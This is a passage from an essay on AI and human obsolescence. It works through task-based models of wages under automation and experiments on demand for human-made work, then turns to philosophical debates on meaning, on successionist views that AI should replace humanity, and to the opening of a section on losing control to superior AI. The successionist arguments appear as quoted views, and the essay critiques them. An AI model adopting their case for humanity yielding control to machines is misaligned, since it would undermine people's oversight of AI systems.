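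Unlike horses, people also buy things, and they may spend some of the wealth from AI on work they want other people to do. But people who lose their wages can do this only if they have another source of income.

Leontief thought the most important difference was political. "Human beings are not horses," he wrote, because they can reason and vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and support the incomes of people who worked less. Horses had no say in their fate. Of the horses that disappeared from American farms, about 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses in 1940 and nearly half did by 1956. Voters could also reserve land and energy for human use, which would deal with the danger that worries both Smith and Barnett.

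Finally, people can own machines. If a machine-hour costs $1, the cook earns at most $200 for a full year's work, but a machine rented out day and night brings in $8,760. Two would bring in $17,520 before electricity and repairs, which is more than the poverty line. At that price, people's ability to afford to live would depend much less on having a job than on owning machines or having a claim on their owners' income.

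## What happens to wages if every kind of work can be automated?

In the examples with the cook, an assumed price of machine time limited what a person could earn. Across a whole economy, that price depends on how many machines there are and how much of the work they can do. Economists study this with task-based models, in which all output comes from combining many small tasks, and machines take over more of them as technology improves.

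### An economy made of tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into tasks much smaller than the ones in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing students' expressions. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by compute, the computing power a machine needs to do the task. By this measure, walking over rough ground is far more complex than adding up numbers.

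In the model, people can do every task. Capital, which here means machines of all kinds, can do only tasks below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others. For example, a restaurant with a robot that washes a thousand plates an hour still needs somebody to cook.

Automation pushes wages up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, because machines supply plenty of everything else. But it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker's labor less valuable.

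A small version of the model has one unit of labour and K units of capital, and machines can do a share a of the tasks. With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their main simulations, and productivity set at 1:

output = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

wage = (1 − a)² × output²

If K is 4 and machines can do 60% of the tasks, output is 1 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 4 and the wage is 0.16 × 16 = 2.56. The formulas stop applying once so few tasks need a person that some workers have to do the same tasks as machines. Then a worker earns the same as a unit of capital, which is 1 in this example.

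| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 units of capital | Wage with 16 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 2.25 | 2.63 |
| 60% | 2.56 | 4.80 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wages rise at first in both columns. With 4 units of capital, they fall back to their starting level by the time machines can do 80% of the tasks. More capital raises the peak and delays the fall, so wages depend on how quickly tasks are automated compared with how quickly new machines are built. In the last row, extra capital makes no difference to wages because machines can do every task.

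### Is there a hardest task?

Korinek and Suh's central assumption concerns whether there is a limit to how complex the tasks people can do are. If there is, machines become able to do the hardest one at some definite date, and wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest. Otherwise, there is always some harder task that still needs a person.

An endless supply of harder tasks isn't enough to protect wages, though. There must also be enough of them that machines use up the remaining tasks slowly compared with the growth of capital. With the parameter values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital can eventually grow by 18% a year, and their formulas give these long-run results:

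| Is there a hardest task? | Remaining tasks automated each year | Wages | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1% | Grow 2% a year | Settles above zero |
| No | 5% | Grow 10% a year | Settles above zero |
| No | 15% | Grow 6% a year | Falls towards zero |
| No | 20% | Collapse to what capital earns | Falls towards zero |
| Yes | Any rate that reaches the last task | Collapse to what capital earns | Falls towards zero |

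The growth rates are too high to be forecasts, because capital in the simulations is extraordinarily productive, but the pattern doesn't depend on that. Faster automation helps workers up to a point, then helps them less, and finally ruins them. (For cases like the third row, the paper has the workers' share tending to one. This looks like a slip, since wages there grow by 6% a year while output grows by 18%.)

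Korinek and Suh justify the case in which there is a hardest task by pointing out that the brain's computing capacity is finite. Their argument requires only that each task people do takes a finite amount of compute, not that anything is beyond human understanding. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, a brain performs about 3 × 10²³ calculations at work over a 40-year career. A machine would still need the right program to do the same work with that many calculations.

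It is hard to believe, then, that there is literally no hardest task. Assuming so could still be a good approximation for decades if the hardest tasks are far beyond machines, or for longer if societies refuse to automate some jobs. If human ability has a limit, wages in this model fall once machines pass it. But the fourth row of the table shows that wages can also collapse without such a limit, when there is no hardest task.

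In the simulations, workers initially receive 66% of income. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. According to the formulas, wages end up about 64% below their starting level, while the rent on a unit of capital roughly triples.

Korinek and Suh also simulate a sudden burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks untouched. Wages collapse in that scenario too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that machines could do every task.

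Scarce land or minerals make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that owners of these resources receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even if automation is slow and there is no limit to how hard tasks can get, because the economy can't keep adding machines profitably. But if AI speeds up research, the resulting technology can make every worker and machine more productive, and wages can climb again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but model them separately, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

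### How people can be paid and hardly matter

Restrepo, who proposed the AI-free zone described earlier, assumes that some finite amount of compute can do every kind of work and that the world's compute keeps growing without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds. Essential, or "bottleneck", work has to expand for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without an increase in inessential, or "supplementary", work, such as hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics.

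In this model, machines eventually take part in all the essential work. Suppose people alone grew the food while machines did everything else. As the rest of the economy expanded a hundredfold, food would become so valuable that somebody would use computers and robots to farm. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because one trading partner can be so large that it produces some of everything.

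Some of the inessential work may still be done only by people, but that doesn't make it well paid. People keep doing it because enough of them are available to do it cheaply and compute earns more elsewhere. Their pay has the same limit as the cook's.

Leaving aside any inessential work that machines don't do, the economy ends up with a very simple formula:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to reproduce all the work people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and machines used to make each other more productive, but now their contributions only add up. Suppose that A is 1 and H is 1,000:

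| Compute (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

In this example, the labour share, which is the part of national income paid to people for their work, shrinks almost to nothing. Nobody takes a pay cut, though, because each worker still saves the same amount of compute and the price of compute doesn't change. The labour share here is also the fraction of output that would be lost if everyone stopped working. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

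He also writes that AGI "does not render human skills obsolete" because people still earn a wage. But in the last row, machines working alone produce 1,000,000 units, and machines and people working together produce 1,001,000, only 0.1% more. By this test, people have become obsolete as a source of growth, though they still produce 1,000 units, as much as they ever did, and those units could feed them.

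The labour share would have a long way to fall. Restrepo, citing figures from 2023, puts existing compute at about 10²¹ calculations per second. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ each would make 8 × 10²⁴, so compute would have to grow 8,000-fold from that level to match them, or eight million-fold using his highest figure for the brain, 10¹⁸.

### Why the two models disagree about wages

Korinek and Suh predict that wages will collapse if machines can do everything, while Restrepo concludes that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. Much of the difference comes from which earlier wages they use as a baseline.

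Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute, while Korinek and Suh's simulations start with machines doing 61% of tasks, so workers already earn extra for being the only ones who can do the rest. In the first table above, the wage is the same when machines can do everything as when they can do nothing, and the large loss is measured from the peak in between. Restrepo's model has a similar loss. If software limits automation, workers' pay drops suddenly when a machine becomes able to do the last task that only they could do.

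The AI-free zone wouldn't help workers in Korinek and Suh's economy either, because people who left to work in the old way would need machines and would have to pay three times the old rent for them. Restrepo adds that if land is scarce, wages and land rents together still couldn't fall. That protects people as a group, but a worker who rents a flat would pay the higher land rents to someone else.

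How quickly the change comes depends on whether compute or software is the main constraint. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects machines to take over work gradually while total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful and software is the obstacle, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay and give a temporary windfall to those whose work machines still can't do.

### Newer models

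Korinek, who now leads research on the economics of advanced AI at Anthropic, has since worked on a model with a much shorter horizon. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, follow the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, to which they attach no probabilities. AI can do only office and professional work in this model, so it says nothing about robots:

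| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the economy | 2.4% a year | 5.4% a year | 15.4% a year |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Office and professional wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Electricians and builders do well in the extreme scenario for the same reason that wages rise at first in the older model. Machines make everything else plentiful, so work that only people can do becomes more valuable. Total pay hardly changes, because workers get about 45% of an economy that is 32% larger, which equals about 60% of the original economy's output (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.6). The owners of capital receive almost all of the gain.

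The average wage in the extreme scenario also depends on how readily investors supply capital. It is 9.2% lower than it would have been without AI if investors respond weakly to higher returns, and 30.1% higher if they supply as much capital as anyone wants at the usual return.

Workers can do worst when AI is only slightly better than they are. In one variant, companies use AI widely, but it improves the work only moderately and capital is slow to arrive. The economy ends up 7.2% larger, but it would take 84% of that gain to keep office and professional workers' incomes where they would otherwise have been. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) likewise argues that automation could be good for workers only if AI vastly outperforms them.

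A common objection to these forecasts is that technology creates new kinds of work. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if no new human tasks appear and at about 60% if enough appear to balance automation. Korinek and Suh answer the objection by arguing that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for an AI was a new job, but it consisted of deciding what you want, writing it down and checking the result. If machines can already do all the small tasks, they can do a new job that combines them as soon as it appears.

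However, a job can remain even when machines can do most of its tasks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that a job still needs a person until machines can do all of its core tasks. If every job had five core tasks, and machines could do a random 90% of all tasks, about 41% of jobs would still need a person (1 − 0.9⁵). The number of jobs is therefore a poor guide to how much of the work people still do.

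Genewein and colleagues say that the effect of cheap machine thinking on jobs depends on further assumptions, and cite an essay by Jacobs and Imas, *Economic policy for AGI* (2026). Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, made a similar point in an interview with Patel. He thinks individual economists' forecasts are of little use, because nobody has good data on what people would buy as machine-made goods became cheap. He would rather start from an outcome, such as labour's share of income falling to zero, and work out what would have to be true for it to happen.

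Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, said in the same interview that even full automation of most goods might not reduce the labour share if people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted and spent the rest of their money on services from other people. He doesn't expect this, because he thinks machines will keep supplying new things to buy. A Mongolian economist centuries ago might have predicted that once everyone had enough horses, yoghurt and yurts, they would spend everything else on singers, but people found other things to buy.

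### Who would own the machines?

Korinek and Suh's model contains a single typical household, which supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household becomes much richer because it receives the income from the machines. In reality, capital is owned far less evenly. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of the company shares and funds that households hold.

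Small differences in ownership would greatly affect people's incomes in an economy like Restrepo's. In the last row of his table, all the workers together earn 1,000, while the owners of compute receive 1,000,000. If the workers owned 1% of the compute, they would receive another 10,000, ten times their wages. But people usually buy capital out of their wages, so it would be much harder to start buying it once wages had fallen. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* describes an economy where people still have jobs, but their savings are no longer needed to pay for new machines.

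Restrepo mentions that the government could tax the owners of compute and pay everyone an income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share the earnings. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in their extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of national output would make up for what office and professional workers lose. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, and they point out that no country has made transfers on this scale in response to new technology.

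A government could also protect wages by slowing automation. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start doing this in about year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have. Everybody would have far more if the economy automated fully and the owners of the machines shared the income. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, regard sharing income as the central difficulty if human expertise loses its economic value, because the labour market now distributes income among most adults.

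### The US figures for 2026

The American statistics for 2026 fit almost any of these models. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that Korinek said in September that nobody could yet see AI in the figures for growth, productivity or unemployment. Korinek and colleagues put labour's share of income at 60% in 2026, the starting point for all three of their scenarios. They think the lack of a clear effect so far could mean either that AI's effects on the economy will stay small or that a much larger change has only just begun.

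Economists disagree on whether the labour share has been falling in the long run. Korinek and colleagues cite research that found a decline of just over four percentage points in the decades after 1980. Imas told Patel that changes in accounting may explain the apparent fall, and cited a paper that found no decline under consistent accounting rules.

Even if the labour share fell, AI might not be the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI. But the fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and coincided more closely with rising interest rates. The long-run process in Restrepo's model can't explain much of a fall yet either, because it begins to reduce the labour share only when compute is large compared with the combined computing power of all human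 brains.

Figures for output per hour may also lag behind what AI can do. Korinek told Cole that companies are still working out how best to use it, and that productivity in mental work is hard to measure. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the boom in AI spending has doubled computing infrastructure's share of the US economy. Building a data centre adds to national output straight away, even if the AI it runs never replaces any workers.

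The models also predict that the early years will look similar whatever happens later. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios barely differ until after 2027. In the older model, wages rise at first whether or not they later collapse, so a few years of wage growth would not be evidence that the growth will last.

By 2030 the figures could be more informative. A half-point fall in labour's share of income would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. A 15-point fall, with the economy growing by 15% a year and the return on capital rising from 6.5% to 8.3%, would be very hard to explain without large-scale automation. Even then, we wouldn't know whether wages were about to recover, as they do after the sudden burst of automation, because that depends on how many hard tasks machines still couldn't do.

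## What would people still be wanted for, and would obsolescence be a loss?

Some things people want can only come from a human. A robot can't win a race for humans or be the friend somebody has known since school. The demand premise, that nothing anyone wants has to come from a human being, is therefore false if taken literally. Most models of full automation make the same assumption when they treat buyers as indifferent to who or what does the work. But a few exceptions would not keep many people useful. How many stay useful depends on how much people want things that only a human can provide, how many workers that demand could support, and whether machines could meet it by passing as human.

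The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, distinguishes the outcome of a task from the process. Patients mostly want a correct diagnosis and don't mind how the clinic reaches it, but visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a person painted it. Susskind thinks people may prefer a human process because they find it beautiful, admire achievement, want empathy, or believe that a human ought to do certain things, such as passing sentence in court.

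### Human chess after the engines won

After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov wondered whether professional tournaments and sponsorship would survive once the best player was a machine. They did, and ordinary chess thrived, although teams of people and engines lost most of their appeal when the people stopped making a difference. Susskind quotes a New York Times report from late 2022 that chess had not been so popular since the world championship of 1972. The site Chess.com passed 100 million members that December and 200 million in 2025, although many of those accounts are inactive. A program on a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen, but in 2025 he won the first chess event at the Esports World Cup in Riyadh, which had a prize fund of $1.5 million.

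Susskind's explanation is that spectators enjoy watching people push against human limits. Chess engines have even made human games easier to follow, because broadcasts show the computer's evaluation after each move and a beginner can see at once when a grandmaster blunders.

However, this demand doesn't employ many people. Only about 2,000 chess players have ever earned the grandmaster title, and most of them can't live on prize money. Fans mainly want to watch the best, and one broadcast can reach millions of them. They also don't need a human in every job around the game. Few tennis fans pay to see line judges, for example, and in 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with cameras and software after 147 years, keeping about 80 of the judges as assistants.

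### What people pay for human-made work

In surveys, most people say they value human work. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9% of respondents would pay more for creative work by a human than for similar work by AI. But people don't always act on this preference when real money is involved. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the start of a short story by ChatGPT and told some of them that a human had written it. Those who knew it came from an AI rated it lower, but they gave up about as much money and time to read the ending as those who thought a human wrote it.

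In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games, with 1,025 participants over three studies. Each producer started with a plain game, such as a version of Pong, and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent to improve it. In the competing version, a language model wrote one set of instructions for the same agent and could not test the result. Buyers then stated the most they would pay to play the new game instead of the plain one.

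In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. A later group of 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals also did worse than the AI. All the participants had an AI agent to write the code, so people and AI together produced worse games than AI alone. People still did worse after watching the AI at work, though their next games were more creative.

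Labels didn't help the human designers either. Buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer had no clear effect.

These results weaken the hope that a "made by humans" label will protect people's jobs, but a preference for human work would be hard to detect in a one-minute game by an anonymous stranger. "Human-designed" also didn't mean fully handmade here, because a machine had written all the code. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that buyers might care more about a maker they know, and that music and books, where fans follow particular stars, could be different.

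How much people like something seems to be related to who they believe made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses 542,208 guesses by 11,123 people about whether pictures came from a human or an AI. The two pictures that people most often named as their favourite both came from AI, but people's favourites tended to be pictures they believed a human had made. Perhaps people enjoy a picture more when they believe a person made it, or perhaps they assume that no machine could have made a picture they love. On either explanation, the artist doesn't have to be human as long as the viewer believes a human made the picture.

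Rarity may give human artists a more dependable advantage. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2024) found that people would pay more for a product when the experimenters barred others from buying it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes a later experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% but that of an AI-made one by only 21%, apparently because buyers felt that an AI could always make another. Demand for rarity seems a poor basis for mass employment, though, because artists meet it by selling fewer things.

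### Care, religion and the courts

People who are ill or lonely often want to know that somebody cares about them. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments in which more than 6,000 people received sympathetic replies written by an AI. People found the replies more supportive when they believed a human had written them.

Machines can still do part of this work when people know they are talking to a machine. In a trial with 210 adults, Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) found that symptoms of depression fell by about half among people who used a therapy chatbot. These people rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. The trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, so it doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist. But it suggests that many people would accept a machine if a human therapist cost more or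 took months to see.

Bostrom says people may want priests, prostitutes and politicians to be human even if a machine could do everything they do (Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*). There is some evidence for this in the case of priests. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2023) had a robot preach at a Taoist temple in Singapore, and found that worshippers considered it less credible than a human preacher and donated less. A religion can also require its preachers to be human, which would exclude a robot however good its sermons were.

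The law can also protect human jobs, including those of judges. European lawmakers wrote in the EU's 2024 AI Act that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human one. A rule like this protects a job better than customers' tastes do, because nobody can undercut it with a cheaper machine, but it may not keep the judge useful. If a judge signs whatever the software recommends, the court still needs the signature, but the judge has no effect on the verdict.

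Deciding what is worth doing is different, because people want a say for its own sake. A machine might predict perfectly that a village would rather have a swimming pool than a library, but the villagers could still object if it ordered the pool without asking them. Every adult could go on making these decisions, provided people kept enough political power for their choices to count. It would take little of their time, and few would earn a living from it.

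### How many people could this demand employ?

Imas gives the optimistic answer, that people will still be wanted for work in which the human is part of the product. He calls this work the "relational sector", and includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as art. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the rest of their money on other things. Imas expects AI to make most goods cheap too, leaving people with more to spend on relational work. He also describes how Starbucks, after years of automating its cafés, decided that this had been a mistake and hired more baristas.

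The relational categories employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, or roughly three workers in ten. But that figure covers whole jobs, including the parts that don't depend on human contact. A nurse spends part of the day on records and medicines, and a cook may never meet a customer. If machines took over that work, fewer workers could meet the same demand for human contact. Imas claims only that labour's share of income won't shrink to nothing, not that it will stay at its present level.

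Phil Trammell, the economist who expects machines to keep supplying new things to buy, sets out both sides of the argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with a simple case in which even a mild taste for human services keeps labour's share high. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods per person and L the amount of human services:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

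Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. But prices depend on how much people want one more unit, and another machine-made good is worth very little to someone who already has plenty. If L stays at 1 while machines produce more and more, spending changes like this:

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending that goes to human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
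| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell doesn't think this will happen, partly because people aren't the only thing that would stay scarce. Buyers would also compete for natural beaches, and governments for military advantage. Time is limited too. Someone with only one evening to spare might skip a concert by human musicians, even a free one, if machines offered something far more enjoyable.

In a reply to Imas, Trammell adds that since the Dark Ages, rich people have spent more on human performers than poor people have. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then but still spend almost none of their income on performers, because inventors kept creating other things to buy. Wages in the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector come to less than 0.6% of national output.

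Trammell has the better argument about labour's share, but a small share could still pay well. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 0.6% of it would equal 60% of today's economy, about what all American workers earn now. But most of the money might go to a few stars, because a singer can perform to the whole world. Care would spread it more widely, because a person can sit with only one patient at a time. Clara Collier, in *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, is sceptical of a future built on such work and asks how people would get the jobs. Schools can teach a shy, awkward person accountancy more easily than they can teach them to be good company.

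### What if nobody can tell the difference?

Buyers can pay extra for human work only if they can recognise it. In the computer game experiment, they couldn't tell it from AI work. On average, they put the chance that a human had designed a game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the games humans had designed. If AI poems sell for more under a human name, dishonest sellers will put human names on them, and honest poets will then have trouble charging more for poems they wrote themselves.

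People can protect some kinds of work by watching it happen. Chess organisers search players for hidden phones, and a singer can perform on stage without a recording. Imas expects some people to earn a living by certifying where goods came from. But it would be expensive to check that a novelist had worked alone for two years, so live work is probably safer than work that customers see only after it is finished.

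Machines might also come to have the qualities that customers value in people. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Calum Chace reports Bostrom's suggestion that certain jobs will survive if customers want a conscious worker. Those jobs could disappear if machines became conscious. Someone who wants a listener with real feelings could then choose a machine, though anyone who wants a fellow human would still need a person.

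Machines would have the most trouble meeting people's desire for a particular person. A widow who wants to talk to her sister won't accept a conscious robot instead, or even a kinder and more patient person. But she doesn't pay her sister for the conversation. Much of what people will always want from one another is therefore unpaid, and it can make a life worth living without providing an income.

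### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if AI went well. He imagines a world in which technology has advanced about as far as it can and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work better and more cheaply, but people still have reasons to do things for themselves. His answer to this is a culture of leisure, in which schools would prepare children for friendship, sport, art and conversation instead of jobs. Matthew Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, finds this part persuasive and notes that Bostrom supports it with historical examples.

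In deep redundancy, effort becomes pointless even in leisure. You don't need to exercise if tiny robots can keep your body fit while you sleep, or to study a language if a machine can put it straight into your brain. Even parenting may become redundant. If an AI could be a perfect substitute parent, Bostrom writes, you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting" (quoted in The Independent). He told Bi that continuing a relationship between two particular people might still have value, even if a robot could do everything better.

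People could also set themselves challenges, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. Climbers already do this when they walk up Everest instead of hiring a helicopter. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, doubts that sport would survive so easily. If scientists could calculate from your genes and your training exactly how much you would lift in two years, there would be little reason to hold a weightlifting contest. He prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, setting aside places where the technology doesn't work and a climber who falls can die.

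Bostrom's idea of deep redundancy seems to contradict Danaher's argument that activities people value for their own sake can't become obsolete. Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate the reasons for doing an activity. Danaher points out that most activities have more than one. A gardener may want tomatoes and also enjoy growing them. A machine that delivers perfect tomatoes removes only the first reason.

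People can enjoy gardening and chess even if machines are better at them, but in some activities the enjoyment depends on being needed. A lifeguard who knew that a machine would save every swimmer anyway would only be pretending to guard them. Parenting includes both kinds of activity. No machine makes a father obsolete at playing cards with his daughter, but if she is in pain and a machine could comfort her much better, a father who insists on doing it himself is putting his own wishes first. Danaher is right that people would always have something worth doing, but they could still lose activities whose value comes from making a difference to someone else.

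Philosophers disagree about whether a life without such activities could be meaningful. Under a theory by Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world, which would be impossible if human effort changed nothing. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. He also thinks that great pleasure and beauty could make up for some lost meaning, but Hammerton points out that he doesn't work out how to weigh them against meaning.

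### Sparrow's case that obsolescence damages lives

Robert Sparrow argues that if human enhancement improved rapidly, being left behind would hurt people even if they had lost none of their abilities. In Danaher's account of the argument, parents who enhanced a child this year would regret not waiting for next year's version, and the child would grow up knowing that younger children were better in every way. Longer lives would make this worse, because someone who lived to 1,000 might be out of date for 950 of those years. Hobbies would offer limited comfort, because people judge their own abilities by comparing themselves with others.

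Sparrow's argument is powerful because even a generous pension wouldn't stop anybody from feeling second-rate. But he is writing about people overtaken by other people, and being overtaken by a machine may feel different. Sprinters don't seem to mind that cars are faster. Danaher compares a factory that closes with one where managers dismiss the half of the staff they consider weakest. Both are painful, but the closure treats everyone alike and may bring the workers together.

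But AI may not affect everyone equally. If it replaces translators ten years before plumbers, the translators will spend those years comparing themselves with people who still have work. The computer game experiment also weakly suggests that losing to a machine can hurt. After producers watched the AI design a game, their pride in their own next game fell slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, though they enjoyed the work about as much as before.

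### Danaher's case for welcoming it

Danaher thinks obsolescence could set people free. Most people have to work to survive, and many spend years making themselves employable in careers they never wanted. If society no longer needed their work, they could decide for themselves how to live. Danaher quotes the French writer Anne-Thérèse de Lambert, who observed in the eighteenth century that old age freed women from "the tyranny of opinion". They could please themselves instead of living up to other people's idea of them, as they had to when they were young.

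He proposes a culture that doesn't judge people by what they contribute. He answers the objection that such a life would be empty with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that many good things exist only within particular activities. A chess player, for example, can become brave, decisive and gracious in defeat without the game producing anything the world needs.

Danaher himself raises the hardest case for this view. Albert has wanted to be a surgeon since his early teens and trains for twenty years, but just as he finishes, a robot appears that operates far better than he can. Danaher agrees that this is bad for Albert, but replies that Albert probably chose surgery from the careers his society offered, and might have wanted something else in a culture less devoted to work. This doesn't settle the matter, because every ambition comes from somewhere, including an ambition to play chess.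 If Albert cares more about curing people than about having a career, he should be glad that the robot cures more of them, but he has still lost the chance to do it himself.

The freedom Danaher describes also depends on other people's generosity. Lambert's old women needed someone to feed them, and Danaher accepts that being useless is an advantage only in a society that treats its useless members humanely. His argument is a good reason to build such a society before machines take over the work, though it gives little reason to expect that one will appear.

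### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to calling AI "superhuman" because she thinks the word hides the things about people that matter most. At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system could be superhuman merely because it solved problems faster, when it had no empathy, conscious self-reflection or moral intelligence. People who accept the word may start to think of themselves as slow and unreliable problem-solvers.

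Vallor is right that doing better at tasks is not the same as being better. If a hospital stopped needing its porters, that wouldn't show they were worth any less as people. But her point doesn't show that people will stay useful. Tractors replaced horses even though they lacked nearly all of a horse's qualities. Her argument also relies on AI systems having no feelings, which was reasonable to believe of the systems of 2024 but may not be true of every machine people ever build.

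### Would a worthy successor make it all right?

Some people would accept the end of human rule, or even of humanity, if something better took over. Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, says the aim of building AGI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life. He thinks it would have to be conscious and able to keep discovering new kinds of value. He also wants governments to prevent a careless race to build AGI.

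Others are less cautious. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and critic of these views, collects several examples in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. The computer scientist Richard Sutton considers succession to AI inevitable and says we should not resist it. Google co-founder Larry Page once accused someone who disagreed with him of "speciesism", meaning prejudice against minds made of silicon. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that if we could create artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should arrange our own extinction so they could have the planet's resources.

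If pain is bad and joy is good because of how they feel, it is hard to see why they should matter less in a mind made of silicon. But even if it is prejudice to think they do, it doesn't follow that people should make way for machines. Parents would be wrong to get rid of their child so that they could have a happier one. Shiller also has to assume that people and machines couldn't share the available resources, although there is a great deal of energy and matter beyond Earth.

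Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and a machine that had learned from human writing could describe a rich inner life without having one. If humanity handed over the future to such a machine, there might be no conscious being left to enjoy it. Faggella would also regard that as a disaster, but to avoid it he would need a way to tell in advance whether the machine was conscious.

Torres objects that many believers in succession would let AI replace humanity without its consent, and that some of them disguise this by counting our artificial descendants as human. When these people promise to prevent "human extinction", they may not mean that our species will survive. The objection is strongest against a violent or sudden replacement, which would wrong the people alive at the time, no matter what came afterwards.

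But Torres also opposes any replacement of our species over the next few centuries or millennia, which is harder to defend. Suppose parents in each generation freely chose a small improvement for their children, and after a thousand years nobody alive belonged to *Homo sapiens*. Our species would have disappeared without anyone dying early or being forced into anything, and it is not obvious who would have lost anything.

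## Would a humanity that is no longer needed lose its power or its existence?

The last of the six premises, the consequence premise, is that people who are no longer needed lose their income, their power or their lives. Falling wages alone wouldn't prove it, because people without wages may still have savings, a pension and a vote. On the route associated with Bostrom, people lose control to a superior intelligence whether or not they are still useful, while on the economic route they lose it because governments and companies no longer need them.

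### The comparison with gorillas

People's decisions have affected gorilla numbers far more than anything the gorillas did, though nobody set out to decide the animals' future. The number of Grauer's gorillas in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo has fallen by more than half since the mid-1990s, as war brought armed groups and miners into the forest, where they hunted for meat. Mountain gorillas nearby have increased to more than 1,000, because governments guard their parks and tourists pay to visit.

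Bostrom's comparison is that people's future would depend on a far more capable machine, as the gorillas' future depends on people. He notes that people have one advantage over the gorillas, because they get to build the machine. The comparison gives a reason to expect a loss of control, but no reason to expect the machine to do harm. To argue that it would do harm, Bostrom needs two claims about goals.

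### Almost any goal, but similar means

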